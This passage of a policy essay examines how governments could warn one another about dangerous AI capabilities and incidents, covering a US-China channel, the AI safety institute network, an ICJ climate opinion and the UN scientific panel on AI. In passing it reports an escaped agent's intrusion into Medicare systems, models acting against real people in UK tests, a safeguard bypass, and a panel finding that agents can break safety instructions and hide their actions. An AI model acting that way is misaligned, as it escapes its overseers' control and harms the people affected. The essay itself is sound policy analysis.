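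The Cold War also offers a precedent for advance notice. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and to warn of certain planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that an AI agreement could similarly include notice of major training runs. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a missile launch can resemble an attack on radar, whereas a training run does not look like one from abroad. Notice of a training run would mainly reveal to a rival how fast its competitor was moving. A planned hacking test with live internet access is a better parallel, because it could look very much like an attack to anyone it reached by mistake.

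### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI with the United States. In September, shortly before Xi's return visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that they proposed a notification system for the leaders to discuss. Each side could use it to warn the other of rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and to explain any action by an autonomous system that might be mistaken for an attack.

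The leaders' agreement was much shorter. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which nearly match in substance. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

The more visible difference is that the American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to the American term. Asked about this, Beijing's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. That reply falls well short of adopting the term. The wording probably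 matters less than the absence of any definition of an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The agreement also departs from the IAPS advice about hosts. China's commerce ministry described the September talks on AI as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He lead those consultations, so AI incidents are now handled in the same forum as tariffs and chips. This helps in that the two men meet often and have their presidents' attention, but either government could hold up the channel to gain something on trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from Brookings, recommends the opposite arrangement, in which technical experts talk often and do not bargain.

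The channel faced an early test of this kind in mid-November, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and China threatened countermeasures within days. The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised more cooperation on AI, though without a major breakthrough. That is mildly encouraging. Elmgren and Koh argue that the best protection against such pressure is for both governments to feel equally at risk, because then neither gains by withholding the channel.

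Progress on the details was slower. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents and expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent's main AI announcement after Shenzhen, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was that both leaders want a human involved in any major military action.

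That left the channel to the next round of the dialogue, which the two governments scheduled for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Unless that round settled who answers an alert and how quickly, an official with urgent news would have to use the embassies and the old hotlines. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

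### Telling allies more

A government can safely tell a rival that a system has escaped, but it will hesitate to describe a new hacking ability in detail, because the rival might copy it or use it before anyone has repaired the flaws it exploits. Capability warnings are better sent to allies, who can repeat the tests, look for the same weakness in their own networks and help fix software that both countries use. Allies are also practised at keeping each other's secrets.

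In April 2026 Anthropic made a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Elmgren and Koh write that the release changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI and worried Chinese experts. They do not say which foreign governments were briefed on the model, by whom or when. Those facts would show whether allies heard early enough to start repairing their systems while few people had the model.

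The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has discussed a technology stability board, which could give allies a permanent place to send such warnings. With a small staff on call and an agreed list of technical contacts in each capital, the board could forward an urgent alert the same day. It would be of little use for such alerts if it consisted of senior officials who met a few times a year to compare policies.

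Groups of allies can also unsettle the rival that a sender wants to keep calm. On 16 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. The Chinese news report *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (界面, 2026) says that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles in AI. A country in neither group could make the same complaint about a channel between Washington and Beijing.

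### The states left outside

The main objection to choosing recipients this way is that it can leave out other states at risk. An American agent can harm people in Kenya or Peru as easily as people in China, but a channel between the two leading powers does not oblige anyone to tell Kenya or Peru. Even the broader version that Bessent and He discussed, which covered rogue AI anywhere in the world, would have sent news of an agent in Australian servers to Beijing but not necessarily to Canberra.

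Supporters of a small channel reply that it can start sooner and widen later. Some evidence supports the claim about speed. Only four months passed between Trump's visit to Beijing and the September agreement, and a treaty open to every state would surely have taken longer. But getting a channel running takes longer than agreeing to it, and nearly two months after the summit, neither government had publicly named the people who would answer it.

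The promise to widen later is weaker. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to allow broader participation "as conditions allow", but they name no date or event that would bring this about. Their reasons for having two members, easier coordination and fewer competing agendas, will still apply when a third country asks to join, so the original pair may never see a good moment to expand.

Some outsiders will arrange their own channels. 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that Australia and China agreed in November 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. The dialogue would not have helped with the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was American. Australia is also a rich country whose prime minister meets Xi, and a poorer state with the same exposure might wait much longer for an invitation.

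The two powers could help other countries without admitting them to the arrangement. Each alert could list the other countries the sender believes are affected and state whether they know. The sender would then have to inform those countries itself, perhaps within a day, in a shorter message that left out anything sensitive. This would take little effort when the sender knows which countries are affected, but it usually doesn't know this for a general hacking ability.

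## Notifying every state

If a sender cannot tell which countries a dangerous ability threatens, it could tell every country. Kenya and Peru would then be told at the same time as China, without having to prove that they were at risk or wait for an invitation to join someone else's channel.

The argument for notifying every state is that the danger could reach any of them. A model that finds flaws in common server software threatens every country that runs the software, and a model that helps somebody make a contagious virus threatens people everywhere. Nobody can predict where an attacker will strike or where a virus will appear. If states owe the duty to prevent such harm to the international community as a whole, and not just to particular neighbours, then every state has a legal interest in whether the state of origin fulfils that duty, and the state of origin should therefore notify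 them all.

The factual part of this is true of some AI risks, though it fits the virus better than the software, because sales and download records show roughly who runs a program. But working out the exposure of 190 countries takes time, and telling an unexposed country by mistake does little harm if the message is short.

The legal argument is harder to support. Lawyers call a duty owed to all states an obligation erga omnes (Latin for "towards all"), and any state may invoke its breach. The classic examples are the bans on genocide and slavery. No international court has held that a duty to prevent harm from AI is erga omnes, so advocates have to argue from the closest legal authority, which concerns the climate.

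### The 2025 climate opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court held that the duty to prevent environmental harm extends to global environmental concerns. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the pollution of a shared river. The Court also held that climate change poses "a quintessentially universal risk to all States".

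In paragraph 299, the Court said that preventing harm with due diligence, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a state, "sometimes" implies an obligation to notify other states and consult them in good faith. Under its 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua, this obligation applies when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and notice is necessary to work out how to prevent it. The Court considered notification and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity, such as a change of policy on extracting fossil fuels, significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. It also considered them particularly warranted for information that states need to cooperate meaningfully against the effects of emissions.

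In paragraphs 440 to 442, the Court addressed who may complain about a breach. It reasoned that all states share an interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas", and concluded that the customary duties to protect the environment from greenhouse gas emissions are obligations erga omnes. Any state may therefore invoke another's responsibility for breaking them, whereas only parties to the climate treaties may do so for breaches of those treaties. Chen (2026) notes in *Identification of Erga Omnes Standing* that the Court had recognised such obligations before, but without linking them to standing, the right to bring a claim. Specialists had broadly expected the finding, according to *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*.

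A state that has suffered no damage has weaker remedies. Under paragraph 443, it cannot claim reparation for itself, but it can demand that the offender stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and make reparation to those who suffered damage. If a similar rule applied to AI and the United States failed to warn Kenya, Germany could formally protest, so Kenya would not have to confront the United States alone.

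The opinion is not binding, but Wewerinke-Singh (2025) argues in *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that it carries the highest legal weight because it clarifies law that does bind states. She was lead counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, so she is hardly neutral, but few international lawyers would dispute the point.

Anyone arguing for a duty to notify every state has to derive it by combining paragraph 299 with paragraphs 440 to 442, because paragraph 299 does not contain the words "all states" and paragraphs 440 to 442 do not mention notification.

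### Broad and narrow readings

The Court referred in general terms to obligations "pertaining to the protection of the climate system". In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée infers from this that states owe all their harm-prevention duties erga omnes, including the procedural ones. She also stresses that a state can break these duties before any harm has happened. That would matter a great deal for capability warnings, which are most useful before anyone has been hurt.

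Suppose a government approves an enormous gas field without notifying the island states that rising seas threaten. On Brunnée's reading, landlocked Bolivia could object, but it does not follow that Bolivia should have been notified too. Similarly, any state may protest when another breaks the ban on torture, but no one infers from this that every state must receive reports from every prison.

Advitiya Pathak, a law student, takes that extra step in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), arguing that the duty in paragraph 299 runs to the international community as a whole. It would cover licensing rounds and subsidies as well as single projects, so governments would have to consult more or less continuously. (Pathak also writes that the Court limited uninjured states to demanding an end to the breach and a promise not to repeat it. This overlooks their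 right under paragraph 443 to seek reparation for others.)

Christina Voigt, a specialist in climate law, reads the paragraph much more narrowly. In Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), she lists notification and consultation as one of eight factors for judging due diligence. She describes due diligence as a standard for measuring how a state performs some other obligation, not as an obligation in itself. Völkerrechtsblog quotes her as saying that notice is especially warranted for planned fossil fuel projects that may affect other states' plans to phase out such fuels or adopt renewable energy. A government would therefore consider a single project and identify the states whose plans it might disrupt.

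Mayer (2026) is more cautious still, writing in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that the Court only suggests that the duty of prevention may imply notification. In his view, judges could presume a lack of due diligence from repeated failures to take expected steps, and the state could rebut that presumption. A single failure to notify would rarely be enough to establish a breach, but it might be if notification is also a separate rule of customary law. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points out that lawyers have previously treated notification both as part of due diligence and as a separate rule.

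The narrow reading fits paragraph 299 better, mainly because of the word "sometimes" and the condition that notice be necessary. Brunnée is probably right that any state could object if a state of origin failed to give the required notice, but this is compatible with the state of origin having to notify only some states, as the narrow reading might require.

### From a shared climate to AI

The Court's reasoning about commons applies poorly to AI. The atmosphere surrounds every state and belongs to no state, whereas the internet, another possible commons, runs on cables and computers that have owners and are mostly on some state's territory. The reasoning fits a virus designed with a model's help better, since all states share an interest in avoiding a pandemic. The Court's phrase "global common goods, such as the climate system" allows for other examples, but the Court gave only environmental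 ones.

The causes differ too. Every state emits greenhouse gases, and the Court emphasised that the danger comes from their combined activities, so states have to coordinate to avert it. A few companies in a few countries create most of the danger from frontier AI. This removes one of the Court's reasons for requiring cooperation, but it arguably gives other states a better case for notice, because their officials have no way of discovering what a company's testers have just found, whereas scientists anywhere can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

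The Court's opinion also depended heavily on scientific consensus. The Court called the risk to the climate system "indisputably established" and relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Nobody has comparable authority on AI risk, although the UN's new scientific panel on AI may acquire it.

The opinion applies most directly to AI's electricity use. Even on Voigt's reading, a government that changed its energy policy to build large gas-fired power stations for data centres might have to notify other states about the emissions. The opinion would not oblige it to reveal anything about what the models in those data centres could do.

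The Court did not consider AI. It did not hold that states owe the whole world a duty to prevent harm from software, or that a state must notify every other state about anything. It also set no deadline for notice and did not say what a notice must contain. Paragraph 299 concerns planned activities, so it does not settle who should receive an incident report. A right to complain is also weaker without a court to hear the complaint. The Court can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so both could ignore a German protest on Kenya's behalf.

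### Launches, space missions and research at sea

A duty to notify every state about AI would therefore almost certainly need a new agreement. Governments have made roughly similar agreements for missiles, outer space and the high seas.

| Arrangement | Who sends | Who receives | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | Member states, before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket | All other members, through a contact office in Austria | General class of missile or rocket, launch window, launch area and direction |
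| Outer Space Treaty, Article XI (1967) | Parties active in space | The UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists | The nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities |
| High seas biodiversity agreement (2023) | Parties whose researchers plan to collect genetic material from marine life, or that assess an activity's environmental effects | Anyone, through an open online clearing-house | For collection: purpose, area, methods, dates and the people responsible. For other activities: environmental assessments |

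The Hague Code is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it commits states to very little. A launch notice contains just enough information for another government to recognise the launch and not mistake it for an attack. It need not describe the payload or the design.

More than 140 states have joined the Code, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Members have not always sent notices. The United States joined at the start but announced only in 2010 that it would send them, and Russia stopped sending them for a time from 2008. States outside the Code choose whom to notify. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it gave the United States some warning, but the government of Kiribati, a Pacific island state, said it had received none.

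Article XI is legally binding, but parties have to inform others only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Each government judges for itself what is practicable, and governments say little about their military satellites. The Secretary-General should be ready to pass the information on immediately. Parties must also inform the public, so the article would be a poor model for warning states about an unrepaired software flaw.

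Article V of the same treaty is closer to an incident-reporting rule. Parties must immediately tell one another, or the Secretary-General, about phenomena they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. In December 2021 China used it to report that satellites of the American company SpaceX had come dangerously close to its space station in July and October. China gave this notice months after the first incident and weeks after the second. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision, so the two governments disagreed about whether there was anything to report. States would have the same dispute over AI incidents unless they first agreed on a threshold for reporting them.

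The high seas agreement took effect only in January 2026, and its parties have until January 2027 to hold their first conference, so it has no real record of compliance. Its clearing-house gives each notice of planned sample collection, due six months ahead or as early as possible, an identifier that later users of the samples can cite. This is worth copying for AI because companies often sell one model under several names, and a fixed identifier would let a government see that two warnings concern the same system.

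States have an obvious reason to announce missile launches, because the notice protects them from retaliation, whereas a government that reports a dangerous ability in a domestic company's model gets embarrassment and awkward questions. States would probably comply with a universal duty to send capability warnings even less consistently than they have with the Hague Code.

### A notice short enough to send to everyone

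Even perfect compliance could do harm if each notice contained a full technical report. Most governments lack the experts to use such a report, and a busy ministry would soon stop reading them because it would get too many. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 could have generated ten notices by themselves.

The more serious problem is that some recipients would be hostile. Notifying every state means notifying North Korea, whose government hackers have stolen large sums from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A report explaining how a model breaks into industrial equipment would help those hackers more than it would help a water ministry with two computer specialists.

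These are objections to the length and detail of the message more than to the number of recipients. A universal notice could state only that a danger exists, which state is responsible and whom to call. For an invented model from an invented Norwegian company, it might read:

> **Notice to all states, 3 March 2027**
>
> Testing has found a dangerous ability in Halden-4, an unreleased AI model that Nordlys Systems is developing in Oslo. The ability concerns networked control equipment in water and sewage plants. We know of no harm so far. Norway is the responsible state. Governments can reach the duty officer at Norway's AI incident desk at any hour, on the secure line listed in the January directory. Those whose plants use such equipment should call by 10 March.

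An official with no training in AI can read this warning in a minute. It names the sector, so a ministry can tell whether the warning is relevant, but leaves out the make of equipment, the flaw and the method of attack. The official in Lima can ask the water companies what equipment they use and whether they could run their plants by hand for a while, and then call Oslo with a specific question.

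North Korea would still learn that Halden-4 exists and may be worth stealing. Norway could leave out the model's name until release with little harm to anyone, because foreign governments cannot test or block a model that only its developer can use. They would need the name after release. Norway should also assume that a message to 190 governments will leak, and write it accordingly.

The notice solves the volume problem only if states reserve it for serious dangers whose victims they cannot identify. An incident with a known victim still calls for a direct message. Near misses without urgent consequences could wait for a periodic list.

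The telephone call is the weak point because Norway would decide who gets the details. It might answer Sweden within an hour and Peru within a month, which would bring back much of the favouritism that a universal notice is supposed to avoid. An agreement could set a deadline for replies and require written reasons for a refusal, as the 2001 Articles do when a state denies that it has to notify. It could also entitle every caller to basic protective advice, such as which connections to switch off, even if Norway kept the flaw secret.

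## Notifying the network of AI safety institutes

Norway would find it easier to explain the flaw to people who test AI models for a living. Several governments employ such people in AI safety institutes, and ten of these bodies have belonged to an international network since 2024. A sender could give all ten the technical details at once, instead of choosing among callers, and leave each to advise its own government. (Norway has no seat in the network, so it would have to ask a member to pass the details on.)

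### What the members have agreed to do

The network grew out of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union declared their ambition to create it. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), steps towards cooperation "may include" monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The announcement sounded firmer, because the network's work would include such monitoring, according to Digitalisation World's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

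The plan no longer included incidents when the institutes launched the network in San Francisco that November. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a "forum" with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Members plan to share research results and may test models jointly, "as appropriate". The statement establishes no duty to report incidents, no reporting deadline and no secure channel.

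In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the UK as coordinator. The American member, the Commerce Department's CAISI, had already removed "safety" from its own name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Shortly before meeting again in July 2026, the network completed its first guidance document. The document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice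 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

No treaty created the network, and agreements its members reach at meetings cannot bind their governments. Some pairs of institutes work together more closely. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute, and they later examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI together. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings. Institutes that work together like this presumably also share urgent news, but nothing the network has published requires them to.

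The network covers 35 states, counting all 27 EU countries, and leaves out more than 150. It has no member in Latin America or the Middle East, and Kenya is its only member in Africa. The founding members said they planned to share information and tools with countries everywhere, "where appropriate", which would allow them to warn a non-member such as Peru but does not commit them to doing so.

China is also outside the network, and it is unclear which Chinese body would join. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work.

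### The rapid response proposal

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes that national institutes form a standing Rapid Response Network, with new binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. China would take part through a body that the article calls the China AI Development and Safety Network.

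At the same time, the major economies would sign notification agreements modelled on nuclear hotlines. If a regulator in one country identified a widespread harm, its counterparts elsewhere would have to respond as far as their domestic powers allowed. The agreements could also set a minimum response that every signatory could manage. According to the article, such agreements would probably take months, because they need no new treaty body, and would lay the groundwork for a later agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

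Just Security's main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 Grok began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. xAI blocked them only where they were illegal. Just Security attributes this patchy result to the lack of any channel for a rapid joint response.

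Grok is a weak example for an argument about notification, because the images were public and nobody needed to be told. The article says that major jurisdictions responded within days. They had no power over xAI outside their own borders, and an exchange of incident data between testing institutes would not have given them any. The institutes could have helped a little by running the same prompts from several countries to check whether xAI's block worked. But Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, whose governments were among the most forceful, are not in the existing network, and the article does not list them for the new one.

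The Medicare intrusion is a better example in support of the proposal. OpenAI knew about it in August 2026, and both the United States and Australia had institutes in the network. Under a 48-hour rule, Australia could have learned of it weeks before 10 September, but only if OpenAI had told CAISI. If an American developer can take 15 days to report to California, a 48-hour exchange between institutes may not begin until the third week.

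The proposed duty also begins only when harm has crossed a border, so it would not cover capability warnings, the notifications that professional testers are best equipped to write and read.

Including China would help when an escaped agent reaches Chinese systems, or when a Chinese agent reaches someone else's. It would also make the other members more cautious about sharing new hacking methods. The Canadian institute's suggested compromise for publishing test results might work here. As the AI Security Institute summarises it, evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Members could similarly tell China which agent had escaped and how to stop it, but share the details of its abilities only with each other.

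### The institutes in a conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more power. Under their proposed treaty, the institutes would set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. They or other public bodies would test any model that exceeded it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. Both the United States and China would need to join the treaty.

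An institute with that access would often discover a dangerous ability itself instead of waiting for the developer to report it, but other institutes would still depend on being told. Tests that require deep access and security clearance may be possible only in the developer's home country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. Testers in Tokyo, for example, would then rely on a report from Washington about a model they could not examine themselves. The paper also cites Marta Ziosi and other researchers at the Oxford Martin School, who recommend regional institutes to support states without their own.

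The paper's abstract describes a network with "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states. This is more realistic, because no institute could by itself make a foreign company stop. It also means the developer's home government could thwart the arrangement by limiting who tests the model or declining to enforce a pause.

### How the UK institute lost and regained access

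Few people doubt that the UK AI Security Institute can assess a frontier model. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release in April 2026, the institute was the only non-American body with access to evaluate its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, before the model was widely available, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

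RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the 2026 executive order on voluntary testing provides for the US government to preview new models before any other "trusted partner". In June the government also used export controls to temporarily bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after officials learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the British institute had not received the model, the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no reason. At the launch, it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays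 Financial Times reporting. Some British officials suspected that the US had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic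 to withhold models from UK agency* reports that OpenAI declined to comment and that neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. In its public statement, the British government referred to close cooperation and did not mention the request.

The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. American testers may have already finished with Astra, or officials may have applied the policy inconsistently. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. That seems likely, but Anthropic had not said so.

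The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says the White House and both companies did not immediately comment. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute had access to the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the request, as Politico reported it, did not cover. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list every model under test, so it remained unclear from his announcement whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

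British testers were as skilled in September as in April, but by September they needed another government's permission to use those skills. The companies could have refused, since that government had made a request and not given an order, but in June it had cut off either their own foreign customers or a competitor's. Narayan did not claim that the problem had gone away. According to NDTV Profit, he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

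The American reason has some merit. A model that can find flaws in British networks can also find them in American ones, and each additional group of testers makes a leak slightly more likely. But if officials treated capability warnings the same way, allies would hear of a danger only after the United States had protected itself. The request, as reported, set no time limit, and British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones.

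Washington could also have sent a warning without sharing the model. The British could have used a two-page account of what Mythos 5.1 could attack to decide which systems to protect first. They would have had to trust that it was accurate, but an ally might accept that for a few weeks more readily than being told nothing.

### Whether this is the quickest route

Supporters of the institutes can reply that the dispute ended less than three weeks after it became public, and that this was because the two governments and the companies were used to talking to each other. The institutes' staff understand one another's methods and know the developers. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both described in October 2025 voluntary work with the British and American institutes on their models' safeguards. A new agency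 would need years to build such relationships.

Before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the network should choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration. Warnings about dangerous capabilities meet all three conditions, which is a strong argument for sending them through the institutes. One institute can repeat another's test on a different model, and several can work out together which defences work.

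The argument is weaker for incidents. The American and Australian institutes belonged to the same network throughout the summer of 2026, and Australia still heard about the Medicare intrusion late. CAISI may not have known about it, but in that case good relations between institutes could not have helped. Britain's success in October is also weak evidence about other members, because Narayan was able to raise the matter at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland, and Kenya's institute does not have that option.

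Institutes also keep their access partly by being discreet. Narayan was asked in January 2026 which developers had submitted models before release, and replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A developer that shares a model voluntarily might stop if the institute forwarded every worrying result to nine others.

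Members could avoid that by adding a clause to each testing agreement that lets the institute warn other members of a serious danger, after giving the developer a day to correct mistakes. The institutes could also name duty officers and agree on a standard form. These steps might take weeks. A binding 48-hour duty would take longer, because governments would have to accept it, and after the events of September the American government might want the right to delay a message.

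### From the institute to a water plant

If CAISI emailed a warning to the Japanese institute, it is unclear whether the United States would have notified Japan. The institutes are government bodies or work under a government mandate, so Japan would struggle to claim that it did not know. But states usually send formal notices through diplomats or to a recipient they have agreed on, such as the river commission in *Pulp Mills*. If Japan has not named its institute as a recipient, it could argue that an email between researchers does not fulfil a legal duty to notify. Germany and Italy both signed the Seoul statement but have no seat of their own, only the EU's, and it is unclear whether a message to the Commission would count as notice to them.

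Governments could remove most of this doubt by writing to the network's coordinator to name their institute, or some other office, as their authorised recipient. The sender of a notification would label it as one and copy it to the foreign ministry.

Somebody must then tell the people who run the affected plants. An institute can explain what a model can do, but it will not normally know which plants use a particular controller, and it usually cannot order anyone to disconnect one. National cybersecurity agencies are better suited to that work. When an institute receives an urgent warning, its main duty should therefore be to pass it to its national cybersecurity agency within hours, with an explanation the agency's staff can use.

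Even Britain was still working on this step in October 2026, when Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them and support the people affected. He also said that its vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers would explore strengthening a cybersecurity bill for hospitals and utilities, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

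No member has the job of warning states outside the network. The UK could take it on as coordinator. However, it might hesitate to send Peru details of an American model without asking the US government, given how easily it had lost access to such models. The regional institutes that Ziosi and others recommend could also explain warnings to their neighbours, but someone would first have to set them up and staff them.

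Until then, states outside the network depend largely on what the institutes publish. In August 2026 the British institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organisations during its tests, and that it had changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Officials in Lima could read that statement as soon as officials in Canberra could. But they would need a warning about an unrepaired flaw in a pump controller more than they needed that statement, and the institute could not safely publish such a warning.

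## Notifying the UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel makes its assessments available to every member state at once, and in its *FAQ* it calls itself an "early-warning system". A government with a warning to pass on might therefore reasonably consider sending it to the panel.

### What the General Assembly set up

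The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets its membership at 40 people, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications. The Assembly made its appointments in February 2026, and in March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

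Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. But the Assembly did not exclude people who work for AI companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The EU has a stricter standard for its own scientific panel on AI. Under a 2025 regulation, the panel's experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models.

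The UN panel, whose remit excludes military AI, has the main task of writing an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days. Between reports it can publish thematic briefs on subjects of its choice, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

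The Assembly also wanted the reports to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a model had broken into water plants through a certain kind of controller, but advising governments to disconnect those controllers would probably exceed its mandate. This would make its warnings less useful to plant operators, because that advice is what they most need.

### Two publications in 2026

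The panel's preliminary report (2026) came out on 1 July after about three months of work, including a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

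The first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face, followed on 21 September. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

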